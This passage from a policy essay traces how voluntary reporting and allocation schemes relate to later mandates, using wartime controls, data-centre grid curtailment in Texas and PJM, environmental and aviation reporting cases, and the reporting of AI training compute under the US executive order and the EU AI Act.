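After the war, the government at first withdrew almost all of its controls. The War Production Board dissolved on 3 November 1945 (Purcell, *War Production Board*, 2021). Its successor, the Civilian Production Administration, announced in *Product & Priorities, Supp.3* (1945) that the field offices would close on 31 December. Only one basic priority regulation was then left. But after the Korean War began in June 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act in less than three months, and the government revived the Controlled Materials Plan the following year. Allocation ended again after that war, but the government kept the power to put some orders ahead of others. The Department of Commerce's *defense priorities and allocations system*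 (1984) sets out rules under which certain defence and energy programmes can get industrial goods first.

The Defense Production Act, which grew out of the allocation of steel, has also been used for AI. The reporting order of October 2023, since revoked, relied on it to impose a duty to report training compute.

The national-security clause behind the import quotas also outlasted them. Congress carried it into Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which President Trump used to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018. The petroleum controls left behind a power to require energy data from companies, which a 1974 law gave to the new Federal Energy Administration. The Energy Information Administration, which Congress created in 1977, still relies on that power for its compulsory surveys.

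It is harder to judge whether people become used to controls. The speed of Congress's response in 1950 suggests they do. In March 1982, however, President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have given him standby power to allocate petroleum, and the Senate failed to override the veto. Long queues under the old controls may have made people less willing to accept new controls, the opposite of what Higgs expected.

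The three cases therefore support a narrower version of the ratchet. Compulsory allocation ended each time, but the legal power to bring it back and the duty to supply information lasted much longer. A duty to report burdens firms less than an order telling them whom to supply, so fewer people fight to repeal it. Even the narrower version is hard to prove, because Higgs compares what happened with what would have happened without the crisis. Without the oil embargo, a government might still have wanted good energy statistics.

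### Who decides where computing power goes

Computing power has also been scarce, but nothing like the Controlled Materials Plan exists for it. No American law governs how a cloud company divides its chips among domestic customers, so prices, long-term contracts and waiting lists determine who gets them. Export controls exclude some foreign customers but don't divide a fixed supply among the rest, and the National AI Research Resource serves only researchers who apply. The defence priority rules could perhaps move a military order for chips to the front of a manufacturer's queue. That would come closest to wartime practice, but it would apply only to selected orders.

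Texas has passed a law on which electricity users, including data centres, can be cut off in an emergency, and the largest US grid operator has tried to write its own rule.

### Texas

Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025, covers customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) describes two separate powers to cut their supply:

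- When the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has used up nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it can tell large customers with enough backup generation of their own to draw less from the grid.
- When utilities have to cut customers off to prevent a wider failure, they must include large users that connected after 31 December 2025, unless those users are critical.

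ERCOT can use its power only after the state's utility commission defines what counts as an emergency. The statute creates legal duties, but ERCOT's power does not reach step 4 until then. The commission has until 31 December 2026 to put the law into effect, and by August it had finished two of five sets of rules.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott went further and told the two bodies to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every one waiting. Customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record peak demand of 91 gigawatts, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), applicants had to disclose information including their financing, owners, and expected use of power and water. ERCOT postponed a study that would have determined how much power each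 project in the first group could get.

Abbott justified the pause on the grounds that some data centres had not answered a state survey of their water and power use. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that the utility commission surveyed 377 firms and 28 of them, about 7 per cent, answered. The state then made providing information a condition of supply, as the War Production Board had done. Abbott wrote that any project failing to meet the requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

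The pause did not cover projects that generate all their own power, or those outside ERCOT's territory, such as projects in El Paso. A developer that can build its own power plant can do business without the grid, so it faces a step 3 condition. For a developer that can't, the condition is close to a legal duty, although it rests on a letter from the governor, who could relax it more easily than he could a statute.

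Critics doubted that the pause would change much. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called it "all hat and no cattle" and wanted stricter laws. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) describes policy watchers who had similar doubts because Abbott had left out key details and industry leaders were praising the audit.

The 474 gigawatts is probably also inflated, as wartime orders were, because a developer can ask for power at several sites and build at only one. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, put up money and show that they control the site before ERCOT studies the project. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that measures against speculative requests are taking shape elsewhere too.

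### PJM's changing proposals

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its proposals on power cuts for new data centres have changed direction several times.

| Date | Proposal or decision | Could a new data centre refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A connection without guaranteed supply, which PJM could assign if too few customers chose it | No |
| Autumn 2025 | The same kind of connection, for volunteers only | Yes |
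| January 2026 | A plan for new large users to bring their own generation or accept earlier cuts | Only by bringing its own supply |
| August 2026 | A formal request for rules on this model, and for a register of large users | Only by securing its own supply |
| 9 October 2026 | Federal regulators reject the rules and approve the register | There is no such duty to refuse |
| 16 November 2026 | New types of grid service, including one that PJM can interrupt | Yes, if it waits for or pays for firm service |

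PJM dropped the compulsory version in 2025 after objections from the industry and others, but returned to the idea because supply was falling short. A consultation in the second half of 2025 produced twelve proposals and no consensus, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Outlines Plans to Integrate Large Loads in 2026*. In July 2026, PJM's annual auction for generating capacity fell about 6,800 megawatts short of what PJM needed, even though the price had reached its cap.

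The rules PJM requested in August would have applied to new sites of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured their own supply by 1 June 2027. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* explains that these sites would have lost power before PJM called on customers who are paid to cut back. They would have received compensation at half the penalty rate for those customers. PJM cannot switch off individual sites, so it would have depended on utilities and state governments to make the cuts.

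The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, found that PJM's plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. One commissioner, David Rosner, agreed that non-critical data centres should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. In FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, he says that states should set the order of cuts. He also says that compulsory cuts should come only after voluntary, paid reductions have run out, whereas PJM's plan would have put the compulsory cuts first.

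The federal government had already used compulsion in the region for short periods. In May 2026 an emergency order from the Department of Energy let PJM call on large users with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts, and data centres had to reduce their use of the grid. A similar order ran from 13 to 16 October. As Tom's Hardware points out, PJM's August filing would have made this temporary power permanent. Higgs would expect that step after an emergency, but FERC blocked it. The register remained in place, and since 12 October utilities have had to report their large customers to PJM. As in the earlier cases, it proved easier to establish a duty to report than a power to decide whose supply is cut.

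PJM's shortage may also be smaller than it looked. PJM had planned a special purchase of up to about 6,800 megawatts of new capacity. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts estimate that the purchase could now be as small as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the August rules had already been in force, new data centres would have been under a duty PJM had designed for a much larger shortage.

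The November filing relies more on choice. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), it would offer three new kinds of transmission service, including an explicitly non-firm one under which a data centre could accept interruptions in return for a connection. PJM asked for these services to start in March 2027, and FERC has not yet decided.

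### Cutting power and rationing computing

Data centres have their own generators, so a power cut doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of computing. On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their generators after a routine fault on PJM's network, according to PJM (2026). The sudden drop in demand disturbed the grid, and PJM has since proposed rules to make large computing sites stay connected through such faults. Grid operators may therefore want data centres to use less grid power during a shortage and to keep using it during a fault, but neither rule is about how much computing they do.

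A power cut stops chips that have no backup, but usually only for a short time. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts has about 70,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. In a six-hour cut, the site loses 420,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the rate used earlier for a cloud bill. This is 6 per cent of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A training run can resume from its last saved state, and the owner may be able to move urgent work to another site.

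The owner also decides which work to stop. If ordered to use 50 megawatts less, it could halt a training run and keep its chatbot online, or favour its own models over those of the customers who rent its machines. Limits on new grid connections could have a larger effect because they can delay a data centre for years, but the owner would still decide how to use the chips. It may also just respond by moving the project to another state or building a gas plant.

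A government that rationed computing itself would have to decide whose work runs, so it would need to know how many chips each company has, how many are idle, and how much each customer uses. Electricity meters don't record this, and the information Abbott demanded in Texas did not include chips or FLOP. Cloud companies' billing records contain part of it. The figures on idle chips would be the hardest to get voluntarily, because a developer that reported spare capacity might lose it to other users, just as a wartime factory might lose spare steel.

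## Whether a voluntary first step makes a mandate more likely

In the wartime and oil cases, the government first asked and then ordered. It is tempting to conclude that the request helped to bring about the order, and that a voluntary AI scheme will do the same. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A voluntary scheme builds capacity and habits. Firms install meters, agree on methods and get used to reporting.
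2. This capacity and these habits make a mandate cheaper for both the firms and the authority.
3. The lower cost makes a mandate more likely than it would have been without the scheme.
4. Once a mandate exists, it lasts.

Cloud companies' billing records and the recorders that large lorry fleets already used support the claims about capacity and cost. The claims about passing a law and keeping it in force are harder to test because they depend on politics.

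### A warning and a strategy

Opponents of a mandate use the argument to warn against voluntary first steps. Volokh (2003) observes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that American advocacy groups such as the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union try to make the public wary of small first steps. Similarly, a cloud company might refuse to join a voluntary scheme for fear that it will lead to compulsory customer checks. Volokh points out that such caution can make a useful first step fail, because some of the people who like it are afraid of what it will lead to.

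Supporters of a mandate also use voluntary measures as a first step towards one. Liu recommends starting with voluntary frameworks, which are quick to write and easy to correct, and deliberately building towards law, but warns that the change doesn't happen by itself. Immediately after President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews, some policy advocates asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory.

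A voluntary pledge can attract both companies that hope it will prevent a law and supporters who hope it will lead to one.

### Costs, attitudes and political power

Volokh defines a slippery slope as a situation in which one decision, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The first decision need not logically require the second, or make it inevitable. His main example is the fear that a register of guns would lead to their confiscation. This could happen in several ways, which fall into three groups:

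- **Costs.** Without a register, the police would have to search every home. With one, they know which homes to search, and the register might also give them legal grounds for a search.
- **Attitudes.** People may start to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and can take away.
- **Political power.** If registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and the voters who would resist confiscation become fewer.

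For guns, Volokh finds only the cost mechanisms fairly plausible. He also notes that a first step can make the second less likely.

The cost of a reporting law matters most when some legislators are undecided. In the earlier example, the law would have cost a developer 20 million dollars, or 5 million if it had already built its own measuring system. Suppose 40 members of a 100-member legislature would vote for the law at any cost and 35 would never vote for it. The other 25 think the information is worth 15 million dollars to the public, and will vote for the law only if providing it costs less. The law would then get 40 votes at a cost of 20 million and 65 at a cost of 5 million.

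A voluntary scheme could make people more or less willing to accept a mandate. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of the article's serial version on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that people often take a rule's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound. What they go on to accept depends on what they think those reasons were. They may want everyone to report if they see a voluntary reporting scheme as proof that the information matters, or want no law at all if they see it as proof that companies can look after safety themselves.

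A scheme can also change who has political influence. The clearest example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* is a change to the voting rules, since new voters may support further changes. A reporting scheme has a similar but weaker effect. It creates work for auditors and data for researchers, which gives both a reason to defend it, and firms that already report may want a law that makes their competitors report too. But it may also give the industry an association that can lobby against such a law.

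### Voluntary action that reduces the demand for a law

A voluntary scheme can make a mandate cheaper and still make it less likely, because it can also reduce the demand for a law. The 25 undecided legislators compare the law's cost with the value it would add. Suppose developers build measuring systems and publish most of the figures, giving the public information worth 12 million. A law would then add only 3 million at a cost of 5 million, and the 25 would vote against it. If developers later stopped publishing but kept their systems, the law would again add 15 million for 5 million, and it would pass. A voluntary scheme may therefore be most likely to lead to a mandate when developers have built the capacity to report but then publish little.

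Maxwell and colleagues modelled this forestalling for pollution. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) reaches a similar result in a model with activists. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used six environmental issues to test whether voluntary action changes what people want from government. For plastic packaging, they first asked people whether the government should ban plastic containers for prepared food and drink, then described a voluntary measure and asked again. In the measure, either all manufacturers or half of them took part, and their containers had at least 70 or at least 30 per cent recycled content. Each person then saw a second version in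 which only the share of companies taking part had changed. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more support for the ban.

The appendices, published as *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), describe the samples:

- 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, in late 2013
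- 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change, in 2014
- 1,708 American adults, weighted to match the population, in 2014
- 923 officials from federal, state and local government, in 2015, and another 608 in 2016

The appendices also give estimates that use only the first voluntary measure each person read about on each issue. For three of the groups, they show these changes in support for the strict law, in points out of 100:

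| Voluntary measure | Audubon affiliates | Petition signatories | Officials, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, demanding | −20 | −20 | −12 |
| All companies, modest | −15 | −12 | −8 |
| Half of companies, demanding | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Half of companies, modest | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The share of companies taking part mattered much more than how much each company did. A modest measure adopted by the whole industry reduced support at least twice as much as a demanding measure adopted by half of it. The general public responded to participation in the same way but did not distinguish between demanding and modest measures.

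The second group of officials saw five levels of participation. Support for the law fell by 4 points when half the companies took part, 8 when 95 per cent did, and 14 when all did. The last 5 per cent of companies therefore accounted for almost half of the drop. If this applies to AI, one large developer that refuses to report could greatly weaken the others' attempt to avoid a law.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations, based on survey answers, of how such shifts could affect politics. The side that wanted regulation dominated in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry took modest steps, and 4 per cent when it took demanding ones. The simulations did not include actual legislative votes.

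The surveys have other weaknesses. Only about 9 per cent of the officials invited in 2015 completed the survey, and about 6 per cent in 2016. Most of these officials worked in local government, although the 2015 results did not differ much by level of government. People were also reacting to a summary stating that the companies would do as promised, which campaigners would dispute in a real debate.

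Being asked twice might also have prompted people to change their answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two further experiments, on insecticides and bluefin tuna, each with about 2,000 people. Some participants answered only once, after reading about the voluntary measure, and the effects were about the same.

Other researchers have found support for forestalling outside the United States. In a 2021 article, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer reported a survey experiment in Switzerland, concluding that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate how companies behave abroad.

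Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found evidence across two studies that a company's announcement of a new practice could increase public support for a law requiring it. They studied practices such as selling only cage-free eggs. Adopting such a practice might persuade people that no law is needed, or it might draw their attention to a problem that needs one.

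The difference may come from the kind of law each study asked about. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the company had already chosen to do. The laws in the American environmental experiments went further than the voluntary measures, and most were bans. On cars, for example, the companies promised 40 or 50 miles per gallon and the law would have required 60. When all car companies took part, officials' support for that law fell by 15 points. A voluntary scheme could therefore make a law that copies it more likely and a stricter law less likely. Publishing summaries of safety tests, for instance, might help a bill that requires such summaries and hurt one that requires a licence.

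None of these experiments was about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government to private authority over AI, whatever it was used for. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. This suggests that in most of these countries AI companies would start with public opinion against them, but the survey did not test whether voluntary action would change people's minds.

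### Greenhouse-gas reporting in the United States

The US government began collecting voluntary reports on greenhouse gases in 1995, under a 1992 law. An organisation could report all its emissions or just one project that reduced them, and a little over 200 took part in a typical year. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added Climate Leaders, whose members measured their company-wide emissions and set a public target.

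In December 2007 Congress told the EPA to write a mandatory reporting rule. Congress was then debating a national cap on emissions, which would have needed a reliable figure for every large source. The EPA published the rule in October 2009, and large emitters had to start measuring in January 2010. For most, the reporting threshold was 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases. The duty is at step 5 on the scale of compulsion because the EPA has since penalised importers of refrigerant gases for failing to report.

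The voluntary programmes gave the EPA methods to study, and companies that had taken part had less to learn. But power stations had been measuring carbon dioxide since the 1990s because an acid-rain law required it, and California had its own compulsory reporting. The EPA could have built its rule on these even if no company had volunteered. The proposed cap also explains the timing better than a fall in cost does, although the reporting duty stayed in force after the cap failed to pass.

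On 16 September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitters and suppliers (EPA, 2026). About 8,200 large emitters had to report at the time, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). Under the proposal, parts of the oil and gas industry would still have to report, but only from 2034. The EPA expected to finish the repeal by October 2026 and moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October.

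The EPA had not issued a final rule by October, and it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* gives two official reasons. The EPA had more than 50,000 comments to consider, and its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, indicated that the agency had not yet decided what the final rule would cover.

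The duty was therefore still law in November 2026, but no company had yet had to report its 2025 emissions. The scale of compulsion does not measure this sort of decline, because an authority that keeps postponing a deadline can stop the flow of information without repealing the duty.

Businesses in the industries the duty covers were among those that asked the EPA to keep all or part of the programme. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican from an oil state, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, urged the agency to drop the repeal because they feared it would hurt energy exports and investment in carbon capture. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground use the reports to claim a federal tax credit. This is Volokh's political-power mechanism operating after a mandate has passed, with users of the data helping to protect the duty to report it.

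States also took different approaches. Washington lowered its reporting threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 tonnes to anything above zero. California required large companies to file their first reports under a new law by 10 November 2026. Colorado designed its own forms so it would not have to wait for the EPA's software. But New York put off enforcing its reporting deadline until the end of 2027. A company that stopped reporting to the EPA might still have to report to one or more states.

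### Sustainability reporting in the European Union

European companies had voluntary standards for reporting their social and environmental effects long before they had a general legal duty to report them. The Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit, published its first guidelines in 2000. But when the European Commission proposed a reporting law in 2013, it found that fewer than one in ten of the EU's largest companies regularly disclosed such information.

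The resulting directive of 2014 applied to large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, about 11,700 in all, from the 2017 financial year. It let them choose a reporting framework and named the Global Reporting Initiative's as one option. The voluntary standard therefore made the mandate easier to comply with, because companies that already used it had little new to do. But the Commission justified the law by pointing out how few companies had reported without being required to.

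A second directive, in 2022, extended the duty in stages to about 50,000 companies, set common standards and required outside checks. Many complained of the cost. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt about 80 per cent of them, which would have left around 10,000, fewer than the first directive had covered. The version that the EU adopted in February 2026 goes further and applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than 450 million euros in annual turnover.

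This departs from Higgs's ratchet because the duty now covers fewer companies than it did at the start, although those that remain have to report in more detail than they did in 2017. The Commission has also recommended a voluntary standard to smaller companies, so those that the 2022 directive would have covered are back at step 1, an invitation to report.

### Fifty years without a mandate

On 1 December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

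The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in April 1976. The programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received well over two million reports.

The system separates reports from the identities of the pilots who file them. A pilot describes the event on a form and puts their name on a detachable strip. NASA may call for details before it returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes anything from the report that could identify the pilot. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can use the strip to prove that they reported it. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed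 the report within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The system is at step 3 as defined here. Reporting is voluntary, but a pilot who wants the protection has to report. The system has not moved to step 4 in half a century, even though it has built plenty of capacity and a strong habit of reporting. A mandate would be easy to write but hard to enforce, because often only the crew knows about a near miss, and an authority can't punish people for withholding something it has never heard of. Accidents leave wreckage and witnesses, and a separate law requires people to report them.

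A legal duty to report can come with confidentiality and protection from punishment, just as a voluntary system can. Since November 2015, the EU has required pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation to report certain dangerous events, and the same regulation limits the use of these reports to punish them. The American system therefore does not prove that a legal duty would discourage reporting.

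### A privacy code that nobody sponsored

The Obama administration planned from the start to turn its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights into law. In 2012 it published seven principles on how companies should treat personal data, and invited companies and campaigners to write voluntary codes based on them. President Obama said he would work with Congress to legislate.

The codes did little to build capacity or habits. In 2013, one group finished a code for short privacy notices in mobile apps, but few companies adopted it. In 2015, privacy campaigners walked out of talks on facial recognition.

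The administration published a draft law that year that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the principles. According to Liu, industry called the draft a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups objected that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the draft, so Congress never formally considered it.

This failure fits the four-premise argument, since a scheme that builds no capacity cannot make a law easier to put in place. But it may simply reflect that Congress rarely passes laws on divisive subjects. California's broad privacy law of 2018 was a new mandate that owed little to the federal codes. The state passed it after a property developer financed a campaign to put the question to voters.

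### The four cases compared

| | US greenhouse-gas reporting | EU sustainability reporting | US aviation safety reports | US Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary start | 1995 | 2000 | 1976 | 2012 |
| Mandate | Rule of 2009, in force from 2010 | Directive of 2014, in force from 2017 | None | None (draft in 2015) |
| Trigger for the mandate | Order from Congress during the debate on a cap | Few companies reported voluntarily | None | None |
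| Later reversal | Repeal proposed in 2025 but not final; deadlines postponed | Narrowed in 2025 and 2026 | None | Lapsed after 2016 |
| Step in late 2026 | 5 | 4 or 5 for the largest companies, depending on national enforcement; 1 for many others | 3 | 0 (1 at its height) |

Voluntary schemes built capacity in three of the four cases, but the privacy code did not. The evidence that capacity makes a mandate cheaper is clearest in the EU. In the American climate case, earlier legal duties had also built much of the capacity.

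There is less support for the claim that low cost makes a mandate more likely. The aviation system has had the capacity for fifty years without a mandate. Where mandates did follow, legislators wanted information that the voluntary scheme was not supplying, because few companies took part or because their reports were too varied to compare. This fits the survey results, in which voluntary action by only half an industry barely reduced the demand for a law. The oil-import limits of 1957 are another example of partial compliance, since some companies ignored them. Low cost may still have made these mandates easier to pass, but it doesn't seem to have been the reason for them.

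Both mandates lasted for years before governments tried to cut them back, and neither has disappeared. Their survival is weaker evidence that mandates are permanent than it was in 2024, before those attempts began.

### Why famous mandates are a poor guide

If writers chose historical cases because they were well known, a longer list of them would not settle how often voluntary schemes become compulsory. Schemes that fade away may leave only an old web page, so they are less likely to be well known than schemes that become law, which leave statutes, court cases and histories.

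A list of examples can overstate how often voluntary schemes become law if the ones that do are better known. Suppose companies and governments start 200 voluntary schemes, and 20 eventually become law. Someone compiling a list finds 18 of those 20, because they are famous, but only 9 of the other 180. Since 18 of the 27 schemes on the list became law, a reader would conclude that two-thirds of voluntary schemes do, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

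The four cases above were chosen to include two that became law and two that did not, so they don't indicate how often voluntary schemes become mandatory. They can show that a general claim has exceptions, as the aviation system does for the claim that capacity leads to a mandate. Even the aviation system is unusual among voluntary schemes, since people know about it because it succeeded.

A complete count would remove this bias, but it would still not show that voluntary schemes cause mandates. As Segerson and Miceli's model predicts, firms are more likely to start a scheme when they expect a law, so industries with schemes may have faced a much stronger threat of a law from the beginning. Suppose that within ten years, laws follow in 30 of 100 industries with a voluntary scheme and in 10 of 100 without one. If 40 of the industries with schemes would have got a law without any voluntary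 action, the schemes prevented ten laws, even though comparing the two groups suggests that they caused twenty.

A fair test would compare industries that faced a similar threat of regulation, some with a voluntary scheme and some without. Researchers would have to list the schemes when they began, before the outcomes were known, and follow them all for the same number of years. Estimating how often voluntary AI schemes become mandatory requires the same kind of list.

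## Reporting of training compute and data-centre energy use

The US government required AI developers to report their training compute without first trying voluntary reporting, and the requirement lasted about a year. It has been more cautious about collecting data on data-centre electricity use since a survey of cryptocurrency miners collapsed in 2024. The EU has made both kinds of reporting compulsory, although it initially received fewer reports from data centres than it should have.

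### The American order on training compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power.

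The cluster threshold let the government hear about hardware before anyone had trained a model on it. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the threshold equals 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. An authority that heard about a training run only after it had passed 10^26 would have little time to prepare questions about the model.

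The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies about industries that matter to national defence and makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to answer. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report, and BIS, the department's export-control bureau, ran a pilot survey early that year. This was a direct mandate rather than a voluntary scheme made compulsory, because no voluntary scheme had collected compute figures before. The pledges that leading developers made at the White House in July 2023 mainly covered testing and security.

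Such a survey binds only the companies that receive it. BIS therefore published a draft rule in September 2024 that would have covered every company above the thresholds. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The draft counted only clusters with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order. BIS expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies.

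BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal duty to report training compute has replaced it, although some state laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers must publish safety information. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, a later president could restart the surveys with another order, and a successor could revoke that order just as quickly.

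### The European duty to notify

The EU put its reporting duty in legislation, the AI Act, so ending it would take a vote of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass this threshold.

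The customer in the earlier cloud bill example trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. If the chips run at 40 per cent of peak, the training compute passes 10^25 FLOP on the 29th day. The customer, as the developer, has planned the run and booked the chips, so it already knows the total will be about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It therefore has to notify the Commission based on an estimate, possibly before training begins. It can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument.

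The American rules would not have covered this training run. It used less than a third of the 10^26-operation threshold, and the cluster's peak speed of 10^19 operations per second was a tenth of the threshold for clusters.

A separate European duty also covers smaller general-purpose models. Developers must document each model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. A developer that has not measured the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

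| Scheme | What triggers a report | What the authority learns | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot survey, 2024 | BIS sends the company a survey | Training plans, security and test results | 4 for recipients, 0 since January 2025 |
| US draft rule, 2024 | A training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 per second, completed or planned | Much the same, every quarter | 0, because it never took effect |
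| EU notification | A model passes 10^25 FLOP, or will do so | Which model it is, with supporting evidence | 4 |
| EU documentation | A request from the AI Office | Compute, training time and energy | 4 |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No fine or binding order under either European duty appears to have become public by early December, so both duties remain at step 4. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but must still notify the Commission.

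### Who has reported

The US government did not publish the names of the companies that answered the pilot survey. They may have had little completed training to report. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates models' training compute, the first released model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. But the order also covered companies that only intended to train such a model, so the survey could have collected plans for several.

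European notifications are confidential too, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list can lawfully be incomplete, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and most or all of them may appear on the list late.

Neither system requires developers to tell the public how much compute they used, and few do so voluntarily. The AI Office may therefore be able to get a figure that a company withholds from everyone else. This addresses Google's concern about competitors, but outsiders can't check whether the thresholds cover the right models.

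### A survey that lasted a month

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) did not need a new law to ask data centres about their electricity use, but it did need permission to use its existing authority. Senator Warren's office points out in a letter to the agency that the 1974 law behind its compulsory energy surveys lets it require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

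Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions normally has to publish its plan, invite comments and get clearance from the White House budget office. Without valid clearance, it can't punish anyone for not answering. In an emergency, the budget office can let the agency skip the request for comments.

In January 2024 EIA used an emergency clearance to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres run calculations to earn bitcoin and similar currencies. It argued that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could together strain the grid. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that EIA halted the survey after miners sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive. A federal judge in Texas had temporarily blocked the survey within weeks of its launch, and EIA then agreed in a settlement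 to abandon it and destroy the answers it had already received.

The miners could challenge EIA's decision to skip the normal comment period without having to show that the government had no right to the information. EIA would then have had to prove that a normal comment period would do harm. In the settlement, it offered to seek comments on a regular survey instead.

### Pilots that had to be voluntary

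EIA began more carefully with other data centres, announcing three voluntary pilot studies on 25 March (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that ran data centres in the pilot regions, and used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. It asked each company to report the energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling of at least one site.

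On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for a compulsory annual survey. In its reply of 9 April, EIA (2026) called the pilots "a necessary step" towards a compulsory national survey. It was running them under a generic clearance, an advance approval for small tests of this type that required answers to be voluntary. EIA planned a second group of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both groups by 30 September.

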